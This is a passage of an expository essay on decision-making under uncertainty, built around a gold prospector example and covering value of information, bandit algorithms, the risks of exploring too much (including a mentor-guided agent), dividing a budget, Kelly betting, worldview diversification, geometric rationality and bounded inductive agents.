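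A wrong model does more damage in practice. The theorem promises only that the agent expects to gain by its own probabilities. The agent with two false hypotheses about a fair coin saw every toss for free, and its observations led it into one losing bet after another. Similarly, a prospector who has never heard of pyrite will put a high value on a test that can't distinguish it from gold. Before he pays for a test, he should ask how it has performed at sites whose yields he later learned. Even a cautious agent that uses ranges of probabilities in place of exact ones loses the guarantee, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

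### Exploration needs no special rule

A survey produces no gold, so an agent that ranks actions by their immediate return will never choose one. The prospector, however, is choosing between plans for the whole 100 days. Digging at B throughout should bring 1,200 grams. Surveying C and then digging at the better site for the remaining 95 days should bring 95 × 12.97, or about 1,232 grams. The plan with the survey therefore has the higher expected utility, without any added reward for curiosity.

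Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, makes this point against some supporters of active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents seek information as well as preferred outcomes. They had argued that an expected utility agent would see no reason to look for a clue in a T-shaped maze. One arm of the maze has a reward of 1, and the other a punishment of −1. The agent has two moves, can't leave an arm once it enters, and can use its first move to find out which arm has the reward. Entering an arm at random is worth 0 on average, while getting the clue first is worth 1, so an ordinary expected utility agent gets the clue.

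In a second version, the agent can leave an arm, and it collects a reward on each move. A lucky guess now brings 2 and an unlucky one 0, while fetching the clue still brings 1. Both options average 1, so an agent that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the clue, though a risk-averse agent still fetches it.

The prospector can also learn by digging. Suppose luck raises or lowers his daily find by about 12 grams, and he can change sites without losing time. He would learn much less from five days of digging at C than from a survey, and his expected yield for the remaining 95 days would rise by only 0.39 grams a day. But he would give up only 1 gram by digging at C instead of B for those five days, because he expects C to yield nearly as much. His expected net gain is about 36 grams, slightly more than the survey's 32.

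### Learning while earning

Problems in which each choice gives both a reward and information are called bandit problems, after "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives him information only about the machine he pulls. Finding the best plan by brute force quickly becomes impractical, because he would have to consider every possible sequence of pulls and results.

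In the 1970s, John Gittins found a way to evaluate each machine separately. A machine's Gittins index is the sure payment per pull that would make the gambler indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the machine with the option of switching to the payment later. Suppose a machine pays either $1 every time or nothing ever, with equal chances, and the gambler values a dollar from each pull at 90% of a dollar from the pull before. A rival machine pays a sure 90 cents, so staying with it is worth $9. If he tries the unknown machine and it pays, he stays with it, which is worth $10. If it doesn't pay, he returns to the rival one pull later, which is worth $8.10. The average is $9.05, so he should try the unknown machine. Its index is about 91 cents, although it pays 50 cents on average.

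Always pulling the machine with the highest index maximises the expected discounted total. This guarantee requires independent machines that don't change while nobody plays them, and a gambler who discounts the future at a constant rate. He also needs a prior for each machine and has to calculate the indices, which is usually harder than in this example. The prospector has a fixed deadline instead of a constant discount rate, so the index is only a guide for him.

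Upper confidence bounds need no prior. The agent gives each option a score that combines its average reward so far with a bonus for having tried it less. In a well-known version from 2002, with rewards between 0 and 1, the score of option *i* is

$$\bar x_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where *x̄*<sub>i</sub> is its average reward, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the agent has tried it and *t* is the total number of trials. After 100 trials, an option tried 80 times with an average of 0.7 scores 1.04. One tried 20 times with an average of only 0.4 scores 1.08, so the agent tries it next. UCT, the Go method in Hay and colleagues' tests, applies this kind of rule to a tree of moves.

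The guarantee concerns regret, the total expected reward the agent loses by not knowing the best option from the start. For any fixed set of options with stable rewards, regret under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, though the constant multiplying that logarithm can be large when two options are nearly equal. If the rewards can be chosen to suit the number of trials, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(*KT*), for *K* options and *T* trials. The rule also doesn't use the agent's prior knowledge, and it never entirely stops trying bad options.

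Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, bases the amount of exploration on the agent's beliefs. The prospector would draw one possible yield at random from his beliefs about each site, then dig where the draw was highest. At first, he would dig at B and C slightly more than 37% of the time each, and at A about 25% of the time. As he learned more, his beliefs would narrow and he would dig at the best site more and more often. The method is simple, and its regret in bandit problems grows about as slowly as possible.

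Thompson sampling can still explore far too much over a short period. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example, worked out here with 100 hidden options. One known option always gives a reward of 0.99. Exactly one hidden option gives a reward of 1, and the others give nothing. Over 100 rounds, an agent that keeps choosing the known option loses a total of 1 compared with always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling always acts on a guess about which hidden option is best, so it tries about 50 of them before finding the right one and loses about 50. It doesn't account for how little there is to gain. Likewise, the prospector would still choose a site by random draw on his last day, when he should dig at the one with the highest expected yield.

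### When actions change what comes next

Bandit problems leave out lasting consequences, so a gambler who tries a bad machine can always return to the good one. In other settings an action can limit later choices. A prospector who sells his mule, for example, may be unable to reach another site. Leike and colleagues extend Thompson sampling to environments in which any action may affect everything that follows. The agent draws one complete environment from its beliefs and follows the best plan for it over an effective horizon, which is long enough to include nearly all the future reward it cares about, before drawing again. If the agent values reward at each step at 90% of reward at the step before, the first 44 steps cover 99% of the total value.

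They prove that the expected gap between this agent's prospects and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero. The agent keeps a positive probability on the true environment, so it never stops drawing that environment. When it draws one in which a plan would do better than it really does, it tries the plan and discovers the error. The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses, which a small agent can't count on, and it doesn't show how long the learning takes.

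An agent that maximises expected utility by its own prior may settle permanently on the worse of two actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to its never giving any reward. At the start, trying the second button is worthwhile. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now about 99% confident that the second button will never give a reward, so it presses the first forever. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out, and from then on it gets half the reward it could.

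Forced random action doesn't reliably solve this if it becomes rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t* can miss a pattern that appears at increasingly long intervals. If the pattern appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the chance that the agent explores at any of them after step 512 is below 0.2%.

The guarantee for Thompson sampling compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current situation. An agent stuck in a pit is doing as well as possible if every action there is equally useless. Leike and colleagues warn that the guarantee gives no reason to avoid such traps, and that an agent that meets the guarantee must explore them in case they contain high rewards.

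They also prove a guarantee that counts past mistakes. If the agent can recover from errors and its discounting meets certain conditions, its average regret per step falls to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that no method can guarantee this in every environment if the agent can't recover. Suppose there are two identical doors that lock behind whoever enters, one leading to riches and the other to nothing. Whichever door an agent's method selects, the riches may be behind the other.

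### Exploring until something breaks

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of eventually doing as well as possible. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's prospects and the best available ones to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. The paper proves that no agent with a deterministic policy can achieve the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that an agent that acts partly at random can achieve it, provided that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

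In a 2020 paper, the same three researchers proved that keeping either promise is dangerous. An agent that keeps the strong promise in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They proved a slightly weaker result for the weak promise. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that would bring nearly maximal reward forever.

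The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every action. Suppose the agent stops trying some action after the tenth time, though it keeps getting the chance. One computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent takes that action an eleventh time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and in it the agent would miss the maximum reward at every opportunity, which would violate its guarantee. So the agent must try the action again, and the same argument applies after every later try.

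If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It avoids destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to take such actions. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, since anything that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself. This is an interpretation of the theorem, which would also cover an agent that had somehow made its world perfectly safe.

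One researcher remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Someone determined to rule out every such possibility would have to test this one by jumping.

The theorem concerns an unlimited future and agents that are guaranteed to find the best policy in any computable environment, so it does not imply that every explorer is doomed. An agent can give up that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues think it may be reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring, even though it might then stay wrong forever.

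The proposed agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents designed to find the best policy. The proof of the long-run result requires the agent's hypotheses to include the mentor's way of choosing, and Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's own exploration. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a coauthor's online post about the work, says "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it" and recommends leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted party.

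The prospector can also take precautions that require less effort, such as lowering a lamp into an old shaft before he enters it or testing a new explosive on a boulder far from camp. These tests give him part of the information without his taking the irreversible step.

### A world too large to finish exploring

In the theorems about exploration, the agent can learn for as long as it likes and remember everything. A small agent in a large, changing world also has to consider how long its information will stay useful. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that a flood rearranges the gold. Knowledge of C's yield would stay true for an average of only about 42 of the remaining 95 days. It would be worth about 41 grams, which is less than the 60 grams the survey costs. The prospector would do better with quick, cheap checks that he can repeat.

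In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of problem. A forager chose between two food patches, one better than the other, and the better patch could change after each choice. The forager had a limited number of time steps, which it could spend gathering more evidence or committing to a patch. Even the better patch didn't always provide food. One forager planned to maximise reward, and another to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Both updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

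The two foragers switched between gathering evidence and committing in similar ways. The reward-seeker earned slightly more on average, but the information-seeker's rewards were steadier, including when the researchers altered the environment or the forager's model of it. That steadiness could be worth a slightly lower average reward to an agent that doubts its model. However, both foragers knew that there were only two patches and how the patches changed, so the simulation doesn't show how well information-seeking works when an agent is too limited to represent all the possibilities.

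Such an agent also has to decide what not to learn. If it explores whatever surprises it most, it may watch television static forever, because static is always surprising. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* avoids this with its goal of interactivity, because further learning doesn't make static easier to predict. An agent with that goal must divide its limited capacity between behaving in more complex ways and predicting its own behaviour better. But a learnable pattern can still be useless. The prospector could learn all about the hillside's beetles, but that information would have no value unless it changed where he dug.

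### Signs of too little and too much exploration

An agent is probably exploring too little if all its recent evidence concerns the option it already prefers. Its opinions of the alternatives may rest on one or two early failures or predate a change in conditions. Another sign is that its rare checks of an alternative often uncover a large improvement. A prospector who tries a new site only when his own is flooded, and each time finds several more grams a day, should have been trying new sites in dry weather too.

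An agent is exploring too much when the results no longer affect what it does, or affect it too late. When the prospector has five days of supplies left, even free and exact knowledge of C's yield would be worth less than 5 grams to him. Investigating an option is also a waste if even a very good result couldn't make it the best choice. Repeating a risk that could end the expedition is worse, because a single accident would stop him from learning or earning anything more.

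He can also check his record. Suppose he has paid for ten surveys, each of which he thought had a 47% chance of changing his choice, and only one did. If his beliefs about the sites were sound, the chance of one or fewer changes would have been less than 2%. He probably knows more about the sites than he thinks and is paying for surveys he doesn't need.

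## Dividing a limited budget

Sites A, B and C each yield a fixed amount per day, however long the prospector digs. With constant returns, he has no reason to divide his time once he has finished learning about the sites. He loses 0.2 grams for each day he moves from a site that yields 12 grams to one that yields 11.8, so he should spend every day at the best site, even if its lead is tiny. In *Slightly advanced decision theory 102*, Jan Kirchner similarly concludes that small donors, such as a few graduate students giving away their spare change, should give everything to the most effective charity.

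People who split their resources anyway may do so for any of five reasons. Expected utility already supports splitting for three of them, which are that returns fall as spending rises, that one goal can't replace another, and that people want to learn. The fourth is fear of ruin, and expected utility supports caution whenever the agent would lose something that its utilities include. The fifth, being torn between different views of what matters, is harder to handle because expected utility needs a single scale of value and the competing views may not share one.

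### Spending until marginal returns are equal

Suppose the prospector instead finds three sites where the easiest gold comes out first. The rich site starts at 12 grams a day, the middling site at 6 and the poor site at 3. After *x* days of digging at a site, its daily yield is its starting yield times 20/(20 + *x*), so after 20 days it yields half as much per day as it did at the start.

The marginal return of a site is what one more day there would bring. If another day at the rich site would bring 8 grams and his last planned day at the middling site would bring only 5, he gains 3 grams by moving that day. He can go on improving his plan until no such move helps. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the days he spends at site *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) its marginal return after those days. The best plan then satisfies

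$$r_i(x_i) = \lambda \;\text{ if } x_i > 0, \qquad r_i(0) \leq \lambda \;\text{ if } x_i = 0$$

for a single number λ. Every site he uses ends with the same marginal return, and a site he ignores would not have beaten it even on its first day.

He therefore spends his first 20 days at the rich site, until its yield has fallen to 6 grams a day, the same as the middling site's. He then spends two days at the rich site for each day at the middling one, which keeps their yields equal. After 80 days in total, both yield 3 grams a day, and the poor site becomes worth digging.

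For the full 100 days, let *a*<sub>i</sub> be a site's starting yield. Equal marginal returns require 20 + *x*<sub>i</sub> = 20*a*<sub>i</sub>/λ. Adding this up over the three sites gives 160 = 420/λ, so λ is 2.625 grams a day, and he should spend about 71 days at the rich site, 26 at the middling one and 3 at the poor one:

| Division of 100 days | Rich | Middling | Poor | Total gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
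| Equal marginal returns | 71 | 26 | 3 | 472 g |
| In proportion to starting yield | 57 | 29 | 14 | 463 g |
| Everything at the rich site | 100 | 0 | 0 | 430 g |
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 | 412 g |

Kirchner recommends the proportional division in the table when returns fall. It is exactly right if a site's total return is *a* log *x*, because the marginal return is then *a*/*x*, and equal marginal returns require *x* to be proportional to *a*. But under that formula the first moment of effort at any site is infinitely productive, so every site gets a share. At the prospector's sites, the best division makes 20 + *x* proportional to *a*, rather than *x*. Dividing his time proportionally gives him only 2% less gold over 100 days, but it would give him 12% less over 20 days. With 1,000 days, the best division is about 586, 283 and 131, which is close to proportional. The proportional rule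 is therefore a fair approximation for budgets that are large compared with the point where returns begin to fall, and Kirchner does say that small budgets should go entirely to the best option.

Time spent thinking or surveying comes out of the same 100 days. If the prospector surveyed for five days, he would give up his least productive days, so he would lose only about 13 grams here, compared with 60 at a site with a constant yield. An agent that thinks for an hour gives up its least valuable hour of action, which can be worth much less than the average hour.

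The rule also assumes that returns fall from the start. Suppose two tunnels each need 60 days of digging before they reach any gold. If the prospector spends 50 days on each, their marginal returns are equal, at zero, but neither tunnel has reached gold. When a project yields nothing below some minimum, he should compare whole plans rather than single days.

### Goals that can't replace one another

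More gold from one site makes up for less from another, but some goals don't work this way. Kirchner imagines an asteroid about to hit the Earth and a supervolcano about to erupt. Preventing one disaster is no use without preventing the other. As a simple model, he takes two sources of reward, one that pays on 70% of visits and one that pays on 30%. Someone who wanted as many rewards as possible would always visit the better source. Someone who needs at least one reward from each, and has ten visits, faces these chances:

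| Visits to the 70% source | Visits to the 30% source | Chance of both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 7 | 89% |
| 1 | 9 | 67% |

An agent that needs to succeed at both sources should visit the less reliable one more often. Kirchner calls this inverse probability matching and concludes that funders should divide money between existential risks in proportion to how hard each is to prevent. With ten visits, the best division does match the failure rates, with three visits to the source that fails 30% of the time and seven to the one that fails 70% of the time. This is partly a coincidence, because with 100 visits the more reliable source should get about 24, not 30. Equalizing marginal returns gives the right division in both cases, if the return on a visit is how much it raises the chance of succeeding at both sources.

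This is ordinary expected utility maximisation, with a utility of 1 for getting both rewards and 0 for anything less. Adding separate utilities for the two goals would be a mistake, because the agent needs both.

### Splitting in order to learn

An agent may also try several options because it doesn't yet know which is best. On average, the best result among several options is at least as high as the highest of their individual averages. If sites yield 10 grams a day on average with a standard deviation of 3, the best of five sites yields about 13.5 grams on average. Kirchner uses this to advise people early in their careers to try many things, and adds that they could do each half as well and lose almost nothing.

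That last claim holds only when the options vary a lot. If trying five sites at once halved what each one yields, the best would average only 6.7 grams, which is worse than digging fully at one site chosen at random. With five options, splitting the effort this way breaks even only when the standard deviation of the yields is about 86% of their average. Kirchner does restrict the advice to opportunities with large variability and roughly comparable expected values. The agent must also be able to keep the best result or move to the option that produced it. Otherwise the split produces only an average result, and expected utility justifies it only as far as the information gained is worth the yield given up.

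### Risk of ruin and the Kelly rule

Suppose a bettor has $100 and can bet any part of it, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average, so a bettor who wants the highest average wealth stakes everything every time. Hsieh (2017) notes in *On Kelly Betting* that such a bettor would stake the maximum even if the chance of winning were barely above one half. Over ten bets, this strategy multiplies average wealth by 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2. But the bettor ends with nothing unless he wins all ten bets, which has a 0.6% chance of happening and would leave him with $102,400.

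John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a different strategy. If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of his money each time, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run he wins about 60% of his bets, so his wealth grows at a rate per bet of

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

The rate is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{0.6}{1+f} = \frac{0.4}{1-f}$$

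This gives *f* = 0.2, so he should stake 20% of whatever he has. For an even-money bet he wins with probability *p*, he should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of his money. The condition is the equal-marginal-returns rule again, with his money divided between a future in which he wins and one in which he loses.

| Stake | Average wealth after ten bets | Median wealth after ten bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 |
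| 20% | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 |

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication channel, and proved that at fair odds the gambler's money can grow exactly as fast as the channel transmits information. A tip that correctly predicts a fair coin flip 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits, so a Kelly bettor's money typically doubles about every 34 bets.

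The Kelly stake depends on a probability that you have to estimate. At even money, if you believe the coin lands heads 60% of the time, you stake 20%, but if the true figure is 55%, that stake gives you no long-run growth. *Never Go Full Kelly* therefore recommends a form of shrinkage, averaging your own probability with the one implied by the odds, since the person on the other side may know something you don't. If you trust your 60% and the 50% implied by the odds equally, you would use 55% and stake 10%. At even money, giving your own estimate a weight of one half always halves the Kelly stake.

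An agent can avoid ruin without using Kelly's formula. Suppose the prospector has 100 grams of gold and one chance to bet on the coin. If he has at least 10 grams left afterwards, he can keep a claim that will bring him another 500. Staking everything gives him an average of 420 grams, and staking 90 gives him 618. He should hold back the 10 grams even if he cares only about his average amount of gold, because if he lost them he would lose the claim too.

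*The Isolation Assumption of Expected Utility Maximization* makes this point with an island of 10,000 people who have caught a deadly disease. One drug has a 50% chance of saving everyone, and another is certain to save 4,999. If only the patients count, the risky drug is slightly better, saving 5,000 on average. But if the survival of the island's culture is worth another million lives, the safe drug is worth 1,004,999 and the risky one only 505,000. The ordinary rule gives the right answer once the calculation includes the culture's survival.

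The same rule can also favour risk. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one of 1,000 drowning people, chosen at random, with a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble will probably save nobody, but it raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all of them would want the rescuer to take it. If each life matters equally and nothing else depends on whether anyone survives, the likelihood of saving nobody is no reason to choose the certain rescue.

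### Does the Kelly rule need logarithmic utility?

The growth rate *g*(*f*) is the expected logarithm of the factor by which a bet multiplies wealth. So a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will follow the Kelly rule whether making one bet or a thousand. For this bettor, going from $100 to $200 is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad. People disagree about whether bettors with other utility functions have a reason to follow the rule.

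SimonM, in *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, argues that the Kelly rule is mainly about repeated bets whose results compound. One example is a stock that is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% each day. It gains 5% a day on average, but one good day and one bad day turn $100 into $90. Someone who keeps all their money in the stock will almost certainly lose most of it over time. Someone who keeps 10% of their money in it each day turns $100 into $100.80 over the same two days.

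Demski replies in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* that repetition changes nothing for a bettor who wants the highest average wealth. When the bets are independent, the average result of ten bets is the product of their individual averages, so the bettor should maximise each average separately. The average of 6.2 already includes the near-certainty of ruin, because any sequence with a loss is counted as zero. Demski concludes that if staking everything seems absurd over many bets, the bettor's utility was never proportional to money.

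Defenders of Kelly often reply that the rule gives the best typical outcome, but planning for the most typical outcome ignores gains that matter to anyone who cares about the average. Demski gives the example of 100 tosses of a fair coin, where heads returns three times the stake. A bettor who starts with $100 and stakes half their money on each toss doubles their money with every win and halves it with every loss, so 50 wins leave exactly $100. But 51 wins leave $400 and 49 leave $25, which average $212.50.

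Still, a precise result supports this defence. The probability that a Kelly bettor ends up ahead of someone using any essentially different strategy approaches 1 as the bets continue. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* adds that someone who maximises a different utility function will almost surely end up with less of their own utility than if they had followed Kelly. Their higher average utility comes from events whose probability shrinks toward zero. The economist Paul Samuelson still objected to the defence. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarises his objection as follows: no single strategy can maximise every utility function, so nobody should recommend Kelly's to all investors. Kelly's advantage may also take longer to emerge than any investor has.

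The physicist Ole Peters tries to do without utility functions by asking how a quantity grows over time for one person, instead of averaging over possible futures. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) shows that this approach matches expected utility with a utility function set by the situation. The function is logarithmic if gains multiply and linear if they add. Demski finds this arbitrary, because choosing to average the growth rate instead of the gain in dollars already amounts to taking the logarithm.

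Demski once hoped that a long series of bets would push almost any cautious bettor toward Kelly's rule. But the economist Jan Mossin had found a class of utility functions for which the best policy is to treat every bet as if it were the last, and bettors with these functions never converge on Kelly. SimonM and Demski end up fairly close, since SimonM accepts that Kelly maximises logarithmic utility, and Demski considers the rule a decent heuristic because people's utility seems roughly logarithmic in money. According to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), most people are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, defends the rule but lists among its faults the extremely large stakes it recommends for very favourable short-term bets.

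So the rule suits someone with roughly logarithmic utility, or someone who cares about typical wealth after many compounding bets. Repetition alone doesn't justify it. The prospector digs every day, but gold from Monday doesn't let him dig twice as much on Tuesday. His gains add up rather than compound, so he has no reason to use Kelly's formula to divide his days.

### Splitting between worldviews

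A funder may be unsure what matters as well as what works. In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was choosing between causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) compared two of its options. A malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages could improve hens' lives by the equivalent of one year of life for each cent spent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all. The correct value is very unlikely to make the two options roughly equal, so a funder seems to have a strong case for giving everything to one of them.

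Karnofsky recommended worldview diversification instead, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seems highly plausible. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and method that favours one kind of giving. One of his arguments relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in several causes, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good when spent on the best one and one unit when spent on any of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while dividing it equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

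Dividing the money so that marginal returns are equal does even better. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the total, which yields 15.7 units. Falling returns are therefore a reason to divide the money, but not equally. Small donors don't have this reason to split, because they can't give enough to lower a cause's returns. Karnofsky said that diversification didn't make sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

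In another argument, Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as people with different values. Before knowing which of them will be rich, they might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support the others' causes until returns fall steeply. He estimated that the rich person's own cause would still achieve at least half of what it could have, and that the others would be far better off. He also wanted to keep staff with experience in several causes, in case the foundation changed its mind. He did not appeal to a fear of ruin, because a foundation doesn't go bankrupt when a grant achieves nothing.

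The foundation's current reasoning relies less on expected value. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals. It now argues mainly that there may be no common scale for comparing them. The foundation generally divides money according to how credible each worldview seems, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

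Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that even a funder who won't compare worldviews can waste money. He considers a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose the last $1,000 in each budget achieves the following, with each cause measured in its own units:

| | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 2 |
| Second year | 4 | 6 |

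If the funder moves $1,000 from animals to health in the first year and does the reverse in the second, health gains 10 and then loses 4, while animals lose 2 and then gain 6. Both causes are better off by their own measures, so the funder can see the improvement without an exchange rate between people and hens. But the funder has to foresee that the second year will be different, or find a way for one cause to borrow from the other.

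Sempere considers two remedies. One is to allow trade between the worldviews' budgets, but the resulting prices would depend on how well each side bargains. The other, which he prefers, is for the funder to estimate the relative value of different causes and equalise marginal returns across causes and years. He admits that such estimates are rudimentary for work on the distant future, and that Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises. His argument rules out fixed budgets without trade, but not diversification. If the worldviews have no common scale, trade can remove the waste without determining how much money each should start with.

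### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, connects several of these ways of sharing. Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and Nash bargaining, he argues, all tend to maximise a geometric average. If a quantity takes the value *x*<sub>i</sub> with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, its geometric average is

$$G = \prod_i x_i^{\,p_i}$$

A geometric average multiplies values instead of adding them, so a single zero with positive probability makes the average zero, whereas in an ordinary average one huge value can make up for many zeros. For the bettor with $100 and the 60% coin, staking everything gives a geometric average of zero, while staking $20 gives $102.03, the highest possible.

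*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains the $20 bet as the result of dividing the money fairly between the bettor's possible future selves. The self who will see heads owns 60% of the money and bets that $60 on heads, while the self who will see tails bets the other $40 on tails. At even odds, the $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads.

Thompson sampling follows from a similar division of influence. Suppose each of the prospector's sites has an advocate who wants him to dig there, and whose weight *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the site is best. If he digs at site *i* with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, the weighted geometric average of the advocates' success is the product of the terms *q*<sub>i</sub><sup>*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>. This average is highest when the marginal returns of its logarithm, *p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>, are equal across sites,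 which happens only when *q*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub>. To maximize it, he therefore chooses each site with the probability he assigns to its being the best, as in Thompson sampling.

In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the plan that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to move. Suppose they gain the following amounts from three cities, and a job offer that may or may not come would let them choose San Francisco:

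| | Atlanta | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Husband | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Product | 4 | 5 | 10 |

If the couple must choose between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. But if they have an 80% chance of moving to San Francisco, the husband already expects to do well. With Atlanta as the fallback, their average gains are 1.6 and 8.2, with a product of 13.1. With Boston as the fallback, the gains are 1 and 9, with a product of 9. So they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. This violates the independence axiom, since both plans include the same chance of San Francisco.

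This departs from expected utility, unlike the Kelly bettor's behaviour, which we can describe as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If the job offer falls through, the couple faces Atlanta or Boston with no chance of San Francisco, and would choose Boston if they started afresh. But they have to keep to their plan, or someone could charge them for changing their minds. As with Alice's hidden card, keeping to the plan works best if they actually made it in advance.

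The couple may also have a better way to be fair if the husband can transfer some of his gain to his wife, one for one. With Boston as the fallback and an average transfer of 0.7, they expect 1.7 and 8.3, which is better for both than Atlanta. Choosing Atlanta therefore makes most sense when compensation is impossible, for much the same reason that Sempere's funder should let causes trade.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* is sympathetic to the theory but finds several gaps. Multiplying utilities requires a zero point, since two losses multiply to give a positive number. With two parties, zero can be what each would get alone, but in a larger group it depends on who would team up with whom if the talks failed. Garrabrant had also hoped that the way people group themselves wouldn't matter, but two groups bargaining as units may reach a different result than their members would individually.

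The theory also needs a rule for when to share and when to maximise. Garrabrant would use ordinary averages within some groups and geometric averages between them, but warns that if the groups are too small, the agent may never really maximise anything. If the prospector committed to always splitting his time equally among sites A, B and C, he would keep digging at all three even after he knew which was best.

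## A procedure that joins the steps

The prospector corrected his estimates in one step, paid for information in another and divided his budget in a third. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which does something like all three with one mechanism. It tests rival hypotheses about how to act and follows the ones that yield the rewards they predict.

A BRIA faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks one option from a finite list, which may change from round to round, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume there is any fact about this. The agent therefore never has to work out what would follow from an action it won't take.

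### Recommendations and promises

In this theory, a hypothesis is a program, not a description of the world. In each round, it outputs a recommended option and a promise, which is the reward the agent should get by taking that option. For example, it might output "Dig at site B and get 0.6". Such a program can be reliable without containing a true model of the hillside, so an agent too small to hold a true model can still have good hypotheses. The agent's own output has the same form, a choice and an estimate of the reward for that choice.

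Promises avoid a bias that can arise when the agent tests its hypotheses in different rounds and follows whichever has earned the most per round. Suppose odd rounds offer a choice of 0.2 or 0.4, and even rounds a choice of 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number. Another recommends 0.4 in odd rounds but only 0.6 in even ones. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse one looks better. Random testing would remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to assume that an agent can always randomise. With promises, the agent compares the rewards from each hypothesis only with what that hypothesis promised. The better hypothesis promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and the agent receives the promised reward whenever it tests that hypothesis.

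### Two requirements

A BRIA must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If *e*<sub>t</sub> is its estimate in round *t* and *r*<sub>t</sub> its reward, then the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

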